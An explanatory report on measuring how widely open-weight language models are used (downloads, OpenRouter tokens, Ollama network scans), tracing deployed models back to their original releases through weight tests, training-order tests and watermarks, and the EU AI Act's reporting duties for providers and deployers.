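Ordinary software seems to do better. In PyPI, a public collection of Python software, each package lists, in machine-readable form, the other packages it uses. Xu and colleagues started from packages with a strict licence, which scored 1 on their scale of restrictiveness. The average score fell to 0.42 after two dependency steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. The comparison is only suggestive, because the scores measure how strict the licences are, not whether an outsider can determine them.

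The researchers then simulated rules that Hugging Face could introduce. If the site automatically passed an ancestor's terms to models without their own, the horizon would not move with enforcement below 50%. Many families of models have no stated licence anywhere upstream to pass on. Requiring every model to declare a licence worked better, moving the average horizon to 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and to 19.8 at 75%, although results varied widely between simulations. Part of this improvement comes from an assumption that models with no terms to inherit would count as restricted. This would give an outsider a clear answer, but it might not be the one the original developer intended.

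Xu and colleagues stress that a missing licence does not cancel a legal obligation. A repository can also display a licence that nobody follows. The study covers only public repositories on one site. A company can fine-tune Llama and keep the result on its own servers without uploading it, and that model would not appear in the study.

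## Estimating how many open-weight models are in use

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted about 2.67 million public model repositories on 28 February 2026. Many of those models probably have no users beyond the person who uploaded them. Of the 967,002 repositories that were at least 180 days old and larger than about 300 megabytes, only 66,909 had two or more likes.

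To turn a count of incidents into a rate, a developer needs to know how much its model is used. For downloaded copies, it has to estimate this from outside. It could use the number of downloads, the amount of text a routing service sends to the model, or the number of machines running the model that respond to an internet scan.

### What counts as a download

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 of the most prominent open language models. It excludes image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as search. Its main source is Hugging Face data from November 2023 to March 2026. The report defines a download as any web (HTTP) request to the place where Hugging Face stores a model's files, so a request from an automated script counts as much as one from a person.

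A large model may consist of dozens of files, so Hugging Face counts only requests for certain files as downloads, by default a small settings file such as `config.json`. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site also counts HEAD requests, which retrieve details about a file without fetching it. A program that checks whether its stored copy is up to date can therefore add a download without transferring any weights.

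Lambert and Brand assign each model to the region where its developer has its headquarters.

| Region | Cumulative downloads, March 2025 | Cumulative downloads, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |
| Total | 339 million | 2.04 billion |

Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the 2026 total and Meta's Llama for 476 million. About three quarters of all downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. These small models are cheaper to run, and programmers often load them in automated tests.

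Lambert and Brand also write that the tracked models account for "over 3 billion downloads" in the same period. They do not explain why this differs from the 2.04 billion, but their method may account for the gap. The smaller figure is the sum of the three regions. For the months before July 2025, it relies on data that Hugging Face supplied for six leading organisations, from which Lambert and Brand removed days with abnormal spikes. The larger figure covers all 1,500 or so models and probably includes the spikes. If so, the total varies by about a billion downloads depending on which organisations one includes and whether one removes the spikes.

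Even the public download counts are not entirely stable. Users in a Hugging Face forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, found that some all-time totals had fallen. The true number of past downloads can't fall, so Hugging Face may sometimes revise its counts.

Downloads can greatly exceed the number of copies in use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by 23 May 2026. At half a byte per parameter, the model needs about 60 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most personal computers have. People are very unlikely to have set it up on that many machines, so many of the downloads must have been repeats by the same machines or made by programs that never ran the model.

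Other uses add little or nothing to the download count. A cloud company can download a model once, store it and serve it to thousands of customers. People can also get models from other sites, such as ModelScope. Because the count is too high for some models and too low for others, Meta could not divide its downloads by a fixed number to find out how many copies of Llama are running.

### Counting each user once a day

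In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to remove many repeat downloads. They counted at most one download of each model per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. This left 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025, although the paper's introduction gives a figure of 1.7 billion.

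Lambert and Brand's 1,500 models reached almost the same total in less than two and a half years, partly because downloads grew very quickly after August 2025, when the other study's data end. But Longpre and colleagues also counted image models, speech models and everything else on the site, so repeated requests probably explain much of the similarity.

Removing repeat downloads within a day does not exclude programs that download the same model every day. Longpre and colleagues found a disproportionate number of downloads for models from before 2023, which they attribute to outdated software that loads the models without meaningfully using them. They give the example of vLLM, a program for serving models, whose automated tests downloaded OPT-125M, an old Meta model. For many of their results, they therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

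Counting only downloads of models less than a year old is a sensible way to measure which models are becoming popular. It is less useful for safety monitoring, because a hospital may keep using a model for years after testing it. Once that model is more than a year old, the filter would exclude any new download of it, including one by a second hospital that copied the first hospital's system.

A model's download count can be a poor measure of how much it is used. For example, a firm could download a model once and use it to answer ten million requests, while a programmer's test script could download the same model 10,000 times over 50 days to check that the files load, without sending it any requests.

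| | Firm | Test script |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, counting every request | 1 | 10,000 |
| Downloads, counting each user once a day | 1 | 50 |
| Requests answered by the model | 10 million | 0 |

Counting each user once a day greatly reduces the error, but the script still appears 50 times as important as the firm. The correction also works only if Hugging Face recognises the script as the same user each time.

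The two studies also rank developers differently. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen has about seven times as many downloads as DeepSeek. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues found that DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen 4.6%. The largest share, 16.4%, went to the LM Studio community, which repackages other developers' models to run more easily on ordinary computers. Some of those repackaged models were probably Qwen's. If Alibaba counted only downloads from its own page, it would miss everyone who got Qwen from a repackager.

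### Text processed through OpenRouter

OpenRouter passes requests to hundreds of models from different companies, so an application builder can switch models without signing a new contract. It measures use in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which are often shorter than a word. Token counts reflect exposure much more closely than download counts do, because a model that is downloaded but never used processes no tokens.

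*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by a team from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. The records included the time, model and size of each request, but not the text. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens in these records. In the year to November 2025, DeepSeek's open models processed 14.4 trillion tokens, Qwen's processed 5.6 trillion and Meta's Llama models processed 4 trillion.

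Token counts can show heavy use that download counts miss. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it accounted for 27.2% of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data, without a comparable number of downloads. Presumably, many application builders were using copies run by a few hosts. Lambert and Brand argue that the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads, which seems fair for broad trends, since both measures show Chinese models overtaking American ones in the summer of 2025. But a developer needs to know how much its own model is used, and download counts would have badly misled Xiaomi.

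The open share has risen a lot since then. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open models had 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in a 2026 snapshot, counting only models he could label open or closed. According to NeuronFeed's summary of a Mozilla report, open models were also in the majority, and the seven most-used models on OpenRouter all had open weights.

OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) counts only tokens that pass through the company's own API, so it does not show that open models now do most of the world's AI work. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to compare models and prices, so they are more likely than others to try a cheap new open model. The rankings also leave out the use of GPT models bought directly from OpenAI and the use of ChatGPT's own website. Tunguz thinks open models are still only a fraction of overall use.

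Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it because they found that its user base and choice of models were limited and that its figures were skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere.

OpenRouter also misses a lot of open-model use. A bank that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't need a routing service, and neither does someone who runs Llama on a laptop. OpenRouter's figure for the open share could be too high or too low, depending on whether it misses more of this private use or more use of closed models that customers buy directly.

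The enormous number of tokens doesn't solve this. If *w* is the fraction of all tokens that pass through OpenRouter, then

overall open share = *w* × open share on OpenRouter + (1 − *w*) × open share elsewhere

Suppose OpenRouter carries 2% of all tokens, a made-up figure, and open models process 69% of OpenRouter's tokens. Open models' overall share is then about 11% if they process 10% of tokens elsewhere, and about 50% if they process 50% elsewhere. The 69% figure barely affects the result. Calculating OpenRouter's actual share, *w*, would require a count of all tokens, including those on private machines.

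Aubakirova and colleagues describe OpenRouter as a "representative" view of how people use language models, but their limitations section lists three large exclusions: enterprise use, locally hosted models and closed internal systems. Developers' studies of their own users fill some of these gaps, but each covers only that developer's service.

OpenRouter learns something about what people use the models for by running a classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who have agreed to this in return for a discount. In this sample, more than half of the tokens that open models processed were for roleplay and storytelling. The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, and customers with confidential work have a good reason to refuse the discount. A hospital that sent patient notes through OpenRouter would probably be missing from these results, though its tokens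 would still count towards the total.

Measuring exposure in tokens has the same drawback as measuring it in requests, because an agent may process a million tokens for one task, while a letter to a patient may take a few thousand.

### Machines that answer a network scan

Researchers can also look for the machines that run the models. A scanner sends a short message to a very large number of public internet addresses and records which ones reply as a particular program would. *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by the security research group SentinelLABS, describes such a scan for Ollama, a free program for running open models on one's own hardware. SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that maps the internet.

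Over 293 days, the scan recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. A host here is any machine that answers the scan, whoever owns it. About 36% of hosts appeared only once, while about 23,000 (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for about 76% of the observations.

The total of 175,108 is therefore not the number of machines running at any one time. The scan averaged about 24,700 observations a day, so it recorded at most that many different hosts on an average day. Two other scans had similar results.

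For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned daily from February 2025 to February 2026 and obtained usable data on 362 days. They found 152,137 addresses in total but only 13,254 on an average day. About 6% of the addresses changed from one day to the next, and half appeared on five days or fewer. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted hosts on a single day in September 2025.

| Scan | Total over the whole period | On one day |
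|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys, 293 days | 175,108 hosts | At most 24,700 on average |
| Xu, Li and colleagues, 362 days | 152,137 addresses | 13,254 on average |
| Censys, one day | Not applicable | 21,100 hosts, or 10,600 without likely decoys |

The decoys in the last row are machines that security companies set up to attract and study attackers. Censys suspected that many hosts in Amazon's network were decoys because they appeared to run dozens of unrelated services at once. Removing such hosts halved the count. Decoys may have inflated the counts from the other two scans too.

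A long scan would also count the same computer several times if its address changed. An internet provider may give a home computer a new address every few days, and a cloud customer may get a new one each time a rented server starts. The daily figures are therefore more useful than the totals, although most of them would not include a machine that someone switches on only at weekends.

Over 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS and Censys study listed tool use among their capabilities, meaning that the model could call other software. A faulty answer from such a model can cause a wrong action in that software as well as mislead a reader. But the scan shows only that the capability was available, and some people may have installed these models just to chat.

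SentinelLABS could not determine the type of network for 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on how it classified them, and says it is often impossible to identify who is responsible for them. Even when the network is known, the operator may still be unknown. For example, a scan can show that an address belongs to Amazon, but not which customer rented the server and chose the model. A developer that wanted to warn that customer about a fault would need Amazon's help.

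Most importantly, the scans cannot detect machines behind a firewall or a home router that blocks incoming connections. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from programs on the same computer, so a scan misses an ordinary installation on a laptop. It would also miss a server on a properly configured hospital network. The hosts that a scan finds are exceptions, and there is no good reason to assume they resemble the rest in their models, owners or uses.

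The scans also miss some reachable machines. Xu, Li and colleagues checked only the port that Ollama normally uses, but Censys found that more than a quarter of its Ollama hosts used other ports. None of these scans looked for vLLM or other programs that serve open models, so they may provide little information about the large commercial hosts that OpenRouter uses.

The scans and the other measures also disagree about which models lead.

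| Measure | Most common family | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads to March 2026, from Lambert and Brand | Qwen | Llama |
| Open-model tokens on OpenRouter, November 2024 to November 2025 | DeepSeek | Qwen |
| Hosts found by SentinelLABS and Censys | Llama | Qwen2 |

Llama's position varies the most between sources. In Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data, which include only the ten most-used open models each month, Meta's share fell to zero by August 2025, meaning that no Llama model was in the top ten. Yet Llama was the most common family on the machines that SentinelLABS found during 2025. This difference would be expected if application builders quickly moved to newer models while people with their own machines left the old ones installed.

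Some of Llama's lead may come from how Ollama labels models. The most common single model in the scan by Xu, Li and colleagues was a version of Hugging Face's SmolLM2, with almost 1.5 million daily observations. That should have put SmolLM2 third among families, but the list of families doesn't include it. Ollama probably groups it with Llama because the two have the same basic architecture. A scanner records the name and family the software reports, so identifying the release a model descends from takes other methods.

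### Estimating what two scans missed

If two scans each find part of a population, their overlap can indicate how much both missed. Biologists count animals this way. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If a quarter of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

For two scans, the formula is

estimated population = first count × second count ÷ overlap

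Suppose one scan finds 15,000 machines, another finds 12,000, and 9,000 appear in both. The first scan found 75% of the machines in the second. If it also found 75% of all machines, there are 15,000 ÷ 0.75, or 20,000 in total. The two scans together found 18,000 different machines, so they would have missed 2,000.

Zander, Andrew and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating IPv4 Address Space Usage with Capture-Recapture*, used a more elaborate version of capture-recapture to estimate how many internet addresses were in use. Their seven sources, which included scans, game servers and Wikipedia's editing records, contained 714 million addresses. They estimated that at least 950 million to 1.09 billion were in use.

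The published totals from the two long Ollama scans are not enough for this calculation, which also requires the number of addresses that appear in both. An outsider cannot work out that overlap because Xu, Li and colleagues withhold the individual addresses to protect the people who run the machines, and SentinelLABS's report gives only aggregate figures. The result depends heavily on the overlap, since the formula gives about 266,000 if the scans share 100,000 addresses and about 533,000 if they share 50,000. Any such estimate would also cover addresses that were active at some point during roughly a year, many of which had disappeared by the end of it.

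Even with the addresses, the method would need assumptions that don't hold here. One is that nothing enters or leaves the population between the scans. Suppose half of the 20,000 machines in the example change their addresses before the second scan. The second scan still finds 12,000, but the overlap falls from 9,000 to 4,500, and the estimate doubles to 40,000 although the number of machines hasn't changed.

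Scans taken on the same day would reduce this problem. With a long series of scans, it is also possible to estimate the turnover and correct for it. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, did this for 15 collections of German university web pages, made over eight years. In their model, the share of one collection that reappears in another *t* years later is

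*c* × α*ᵗ*

where *c* is the share of all available pages that a collection captures and α is the share of pages that survive each year. Fitting the model to the real overlaps gave *c* = 0.46 and α = 0.73. Two collections a year apart should therefore share about 34% of their pages, and two collections made at the same moment would share 46%. Xu, Li and colleagues could apply the same idea to their daily records.

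The formula for two scans also assumes that every machine has the same chance of appearing, and that appearing in one scan doesn't make a machine more likely to appear in the other. In practice, both scans easily find servers that are always on and often miss computers that are on for only an hour a week. Suppose there are 10,000 machines of each kind, and each scan finds 90% of the servers and 10% of the computers. Each scan then finds 10,000 machines. The two scans have 8,100 servers and 100 computers in common, so the formula gives an estimate of about 12,200 machines, but there are 20,000.

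This error can be large in real data. Paris and colleagues recount how Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the web in 1998 from the overlap between six search engines. Lawrence and Giles warned that their figure was a lower bound because the engines tended to find the same pages. A later estimate, which allowed for some pages being easier to find than others, was about two and a half times as large.

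Turnover pushes the estimate up and shared blind spots push it down, but there's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. A third source can help because researchers can use it to estimate how strongly the first two are related. Zander and colleagues used their seven sources this way. Those sources worked well together because they were so different. For example, a home computer that doesn't respond to a scan may still connect to a game server. The Ollama studies, however, all used scans, so they are likely to miss the same machines.

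The formula's estimate excludes any machine that has no chance of appearing in any source. Zander and colleagues acknowledged that private servers could not appear in any of their seven sources. If a million people installed Ollama on laptops that no scanner can reach, the counts, the overlap and the estimate would not change.

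## Tracing a running model back to its original release

Suppose the software firm runs its discharge-summary tool on a fine-tuned model from Hugging Face that descends from Meta's Llama. A hospital finds a wrong dose in a summary and reports an error by "the AI assistant". Meta could do very little with that report if it received it. It would not know that Llama was involved, and even if it did, the fault might lie in Llama, in the fine-tuned version or in the firm's own instructions.

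If the report identified the model, Meta could test the original Llama on the same ward notes. If the original also got the dose wrong, other models built from it might too, and Meta could warn the makers it could find. If only the fine-tuned version got it wrong, the person who made that version would be better placed to fix it. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications are built on a few open models, one unresolved flaw can cause related failures across them. A developer can spot this pattern only if it can tell that separate reports concern the same family of models.

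An investigator may have the model's label, its weights, access to a product that uses it, or just a piece of text. The less the investigator has, the harder it is to trace the model.

### The declared parent

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name its parent, the model they started from. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models have this information. It puts the share without a model card, the page that describes a model, at over 50% in one passage and over 60% in another.

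Uploaders supply these details themselves, and Horwitz and colleagues note that the quality varies widely. Software can also obscure a model's identity, as Ollama probably did when it grouped SmolLM2 with Llama. A correct label identifies the original release in seconds, though, so it is the obvious first check. An unaltered copy is also easy to recognise, because its files are identical to the originals. Altered models are difficult to trace when their labels are missing or doubtful.

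### Comparing the weights

If the software firm lets an investigator examine its model, the investigator can compare the weights with Llama's. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a statistical test for this. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is

H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two models, and ⊥ means they are statistically independent. They are independent if each model began training from its own set of random numbers.

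The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units. Each layer has thousands of these small components, each with its own row of weights. Their order is arbitrary, so there is no particular reason for unit 1 in one model to resemble unit 1 in an unrelated model. But ordinary fine-tuning preserves this order, so unit 1 in a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 1 in its parent.

The test works like this:

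1. The investigator takes the same layer from both models and measures how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. An algorithm pairs the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. The investigator checks whether paired units have the same positions, using Spearman's rank correlation.
4. A standard formula turns the correlation into a p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if the models were unrelated. The investigator then combines the p-values from all the layers.

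The correlation is

r = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within each pair. Take a layer with four units. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 match units 1, 2, 3 and 4, every d is zero and r is 1. If they match units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and r is 0. Four units would prove little, since a random pairing would line up perfectly once in 24 tries. A layer of Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units, so a chance alignment is practically impossible.

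Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models that share the architecture of Llama-7B, or 210 pairs. Public documentation showed that 69 of the pairs were related, and the test produced negligible p-values for all 69. When they compared four unrelated models with Llama 2, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.60, which is no significant evidence of a relationship. The test also linked Llama 2 to Llemma, a mathematics model whose further training amounted to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. It found no significant evidence of a relationship between two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starting points.

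This version of the test assumes that both models have the same architecture and that nobody has tried to disguise their relationship. The researchers also built a more robust version that works across architectures. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta probably used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Its results behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs, but there is no mathematical guarantee that they always will.

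Neither version of the test can establish whether one model descends from another or both share an ancestor. If the firm's model matches a medical version of Llama, it may descend from that version, or both may descend separately from the original. The tests also classify a distilled model, one trained to imitate another model's outputs, as independent if it started from its own random weights. Such a model could have learned mistakes from the model it imitated, and comparing weights would not reveal their source.

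### Reconstructing a family tree

An investigator needs to know which of two related models came from the other. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) infers this from two properties of the weights.

One way to trace a model is to measure how far its weights are from those of other models. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so a model tends to be closest to its parent and its own children. In a family of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between them in their family tree.

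The other is kurtosis, a statistic that reflects how many extreme values there are among the weights. Kurtosis tends to rise while a model learns from broad data and fall while the model specialises. If two related models have both gone through specialised training, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent. An algorithm then looks for the tree that links all the models with the lowest total distance, adding a penalty for links that point the wrong way.

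With such a tree, Meta could list the public descendants of a faulty Llama release and contact their makers. But the method requires knowing which kind of training each model went through, and it gives every model at most one parent, although people often merge two or more models into one. Casper and colleagues list mixed ancestry as an unsolved problem, along with working out how much each parent contributed.

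### Testing a model through its answers

The software firm may refuse to share its weights. An investigator with access to the product could compare its answers with Llama's, but similar answers are weak evidence that the product runs on a Llama model. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's outputs were closer to those of Amber, an unrelated model, than to those of Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2.

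In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead use the order of the training data to trace a model. Language models tend to memorise text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. The investigator measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each passage of the original model's training data, then checks whether later passages score higher. Developers normally shuffle their data into a random order, so an unrelated model's scores should not follow that order.

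The effect is tiny, with typical correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. The strength of the evidence, in standard errors, is roughly

correlation × √(number of passages)

A correlation of 0.01 measured over 10,000 passages is only one standard error from zero, so it could easily be chance. Over a million passages, the same correlation is ten standard errors from zero, which is too far to be chance.

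The researchers tested more than 40 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models with published training data. In all but six cases the p-value was at most one in 100 million. Three of the weakest results came from derivatives that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers also found that the makers of a widely used Pythia model had probably trained it on a different version of the dataset from the one named in its documentation.

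Ideally the product would report the probability of each word, but the investigator can estimate probabilities from ordinary text replies. A bigger obstacle is that a tool built for ward notes might not accept arbitrary passages. The investigator also needs to know the order of the training data, which many developers keep private for commercial or copyright reasons. Meta could itself run the test on suspected Llama derivatives. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could let outsiders check the result by disclosing part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

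### Working from text alone

If the investigator has only the faulty discharge summary, the same idea still applies but is much less practical. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two approaches.

The test that needs less compute counts short phrases that the text shares with the training data and checks whether they come disproportionately from late in training. For one Pythia model, the median p-value was still 0.3 with 640,000 tokens of text and fell to 0.025 with 1.28 million. A discharge summary might have 500 tokens, far fewer than the test needed for that model.

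In the more sensitive approach, the investigator repeats the last part of the model's training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original model gives the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was about 0.001. That is promising for investigating a single letter, but a quarter of the trials gave a p-value of 0.06 or more. Few organisations could afford to retrain part of a large model to investigate one complaint. In experiments with very small models, the approach also lost its statistical power once someone had fine-tuned the model on as little as 1% of the amount of data used in its original training.

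Text-only tests may be more useful for large collections of text. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could estimate what fraction of the text on a social media platform comes from its model. The estimate would be a rare source of information about private copies, although it would cover only text that people publish.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

A developer can make a model easier to trace by fingerprinting it before releasing the weights, which means training it to give a particular reply to a secret prompt. If a firm's tool gives that reply, it almost certainly contains the model or one derived from it. But an investigator must be able to send the prompt to the tool, so a fingerprint cannot help trace existing text, such as a printed discharge summary.

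A watermark is a statistical pattern in the text. In one common design, a secret key determines which part of the model's vocabulary is "green" at each step, and the model picks green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text without the watermark should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6. A count of 80 is almost five standard deviations above that and very unlikely to be chance.

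Hosted services normally add a watermark with the software that picks each token. People who download a model control that software, so the developer has to build the watermark into the weights, where later changes to the model can weaken it.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, measured how well such watermarks last. They watermarked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in several ways, made common changes to it and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens after each change. They set the detector so that it would wrongly flag 5% of ordinary texts. The table gives the share of watermarked texts the detector caught for two of the methods. The model learns one watermark through training, while the other, GaussMark, is a small random change to some of the weights.

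| Change to the model | Learned watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Further training on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Further training on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Each figure is based on only 100 texts, so results near 50% could be off by about ten percentage points. It is still clear that compression hardly affects the detection rate, while merging and full fine-tuning lower it a lot. A detection rate of 22% is not much use when the detector also flags 5% of unrelated texts.

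Watermarks also fade fastest in the subject a model is fine-tuned on, which makes specialised tools harder to trace. If the firm trained its model on thousands of discharge summaries, the watermark would probably be weakest in the summaries the model writes.

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) have since made some progress. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, they simulate merges while training the watermark into the model. At each step, they blend the model with its unmarked original and adjust the weights so that the blend still produces watermarked text. With one widely used merging method, this raised the detection rate by an average of 25 percentage points, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The problem matters because Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models.

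Fine-tuning still cut average detection in tests, from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the fine-tuning and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects. Merging fine-tuned versions recovered some of the loss. The tests used models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest open models.

*OpenStamp* (2026) describes another approach, which places the watermark in the layer that turns the model's internal activity into tokens. This watermark survived fine-tuning and paraphrasing better than the methods it was compared with, but its detector does not yet offer statistical guarantees. Without them, an investigator cannot be sure how often the detector would identify the wrong model.

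### What developers document

Developers of prominent open models have published very little about any of this. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports and model cards of ten language model families, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. These were the most downloaded 2025 releases from each of the leading organisations, based on Hugging Face figures from that October. They also examined six image and video models, chosen because earlier research had linked such models to deepfakes.

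None of the documents mentions provenance methods. The documents for six of the ten language model families do describe some effort to keep harmful material out of the training data, so a general lack of safety coverage doesn't fully explain the omission.

Casper and colleagues caution that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. A fingerprint depends on a secret, so a developer might plant one without announcing it. But a hospital with a suspicious text would then not know which developer could check it. A developer could say it has a detector and offer to run it without revealing the key. The survey also predates the 2026 releases, so newer models may have better documentation.

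### False matches among millions of models

A test that works well on one pair of models can produce many errors in a large search. Suppose Meta takes the 2,669,509 repositories that Wu and colleagues found on Hugging Face and compares each with one Llama release, using a test that catches 95% of true descendants and wrongly flags one unrelated model in 1,000. If there are 10,000 true descendants, the test finds 9,500 of them. It also flags about 2,660 of the roughly 2.66 million unrelated models. The share of matches that are right is

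9,500 ÷ (9,500 + 2,660) = 78%

The result depends heavily on how many descendants there are to find.

| True descendants | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 2,660 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 2,669 | 26% |
| 100 | 95 | 2,669 | 3% |

A match with a popular model is much more believable than a match with an obscure one, even though the test is the same. Other evidence, such as a declared parent or an upload date, also helps in judging a match. A match is certainly false if the supposed descendant is older than the release.

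Meta could also demand stronger evidence. If the test wrongly flagged only one unrelated model in a million, the search would produce about three false matches instead of 2,660. Weight comparisons can meet that standard because related models usually give p-values far below one in a million, but watermark detectors need more text to meet it. At the 1% false-positive rate that Scharff and colleagues used, a search based on one text from each model would flag more than 26,000 unrelated models.

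Mapping every relationship on the site would be a much larger job. The number of pairs is

2,669,509 × 2,669,508 ÷ 2 ≈ 3.6 trillion

Testing every pair of models on Hugging Face would take a single computer about 113,000 years at one second per test. If the test wrongly matched one pair in 1,000, it would also produce billions of false matches. Researchers can skip most pairs by grouping models by architecture and starting from declared parent models, but the site keeps growing. Horwitz and colleagues reported in 2025 that it was gaining more than 100,000 models a month. Casper and colleagues conclude that current methods and infrastructure cannot handle ancestry tracing across the whole site.

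If the software firm never uploaded its model, Meta could test it only by learning about the firm and getting access to the model's weights or the firm's product.

Tracing identifies a model but does not show how people use it. If Meta confirmed that 9,500 public models descend from Llama, it would still not know which of them people run, or whether they use them to draft medical letters or write stories. A watermark in the faulty summary could show that a Llama descendant generated it. But every copy of a release has the same watermark, so the watermark would not identify the firm or the hospital, or show how many other summaries the tool had written.

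## Legal duties to collect and pass on usage information

A developer can trace a fault to its model only after someone tells it about the fault. Contracts rarely require this, so any duty to report usually has to come from law. The European Union's AI Act, which has the most detailed rules, requires companies to monitor some AI systems after selling them, keep logs and report serious incidents. But most of this information goes to the seller of the finished system or to a regulator, and little of it has to reach the developer of the underlying model.

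The strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. Others serve purposes the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or deciding whether someone is creditworthy.

### Providers and deployers

Under the definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

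A single product can therefore have two providers. In the discharge-summary example, Anthropic is the provider of the model (Claude) and the software firm is the provider of the system (the drafting tool). CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that obligations may apply at both the model and system levels.

| Organisation | Usual role under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Provider of the model |
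| Application builder | Provider of the AI system |
| Host | No title of its own; a supplier to the system's provider |
| Deployer, such as a hospital | Deployer |
| Private user | None |

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An employer that starts using a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore take on all of a provider's duties, perhaps without realising it.

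### What the deployer has to tell the provider

Article 72 is the Act's closest equivalent to an airline's flight data monitoring. The provider of a high-risk system must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. These data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, according to the European Commission's *Article 72*, but the provider's duty to collect them comes with no matching right to demand them.

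The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions and to inform the provider "where relevant". If a deployer has reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system. It must report a serious incident to the provider immediately. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

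Suppose a software firm sells a CV-screening tool to 40 employers, and the tool starts to rank people with career breaks too low. To detect this, the firm would need the scores, some facts about the applicants and, ideally, the employers' final decisions. Under the Act, very little of this information has to reach the firm.

| What the employer knows | Must it tell the software firm? |
|---|---|
| A serious incident has happened | Yes, immediately |
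| Normal use may be endangering people's rights or safety | Yes, without undue delay |
| The tool has smaller performance problems | "Where relevant" |
| The logs | No express duty to send them |
| How many applicants the tool has screened | No express duty |
| How often staff overrule the tool | No express duty |

If each of the 40 employers passes on one complaint, the firm has 40 complaints but may not know the complaint rate, because no employer has to report how many people it has screened. The rate would be 1% if the tool has screened 4,000 people in total and 0.01% if it has screened 400,000.

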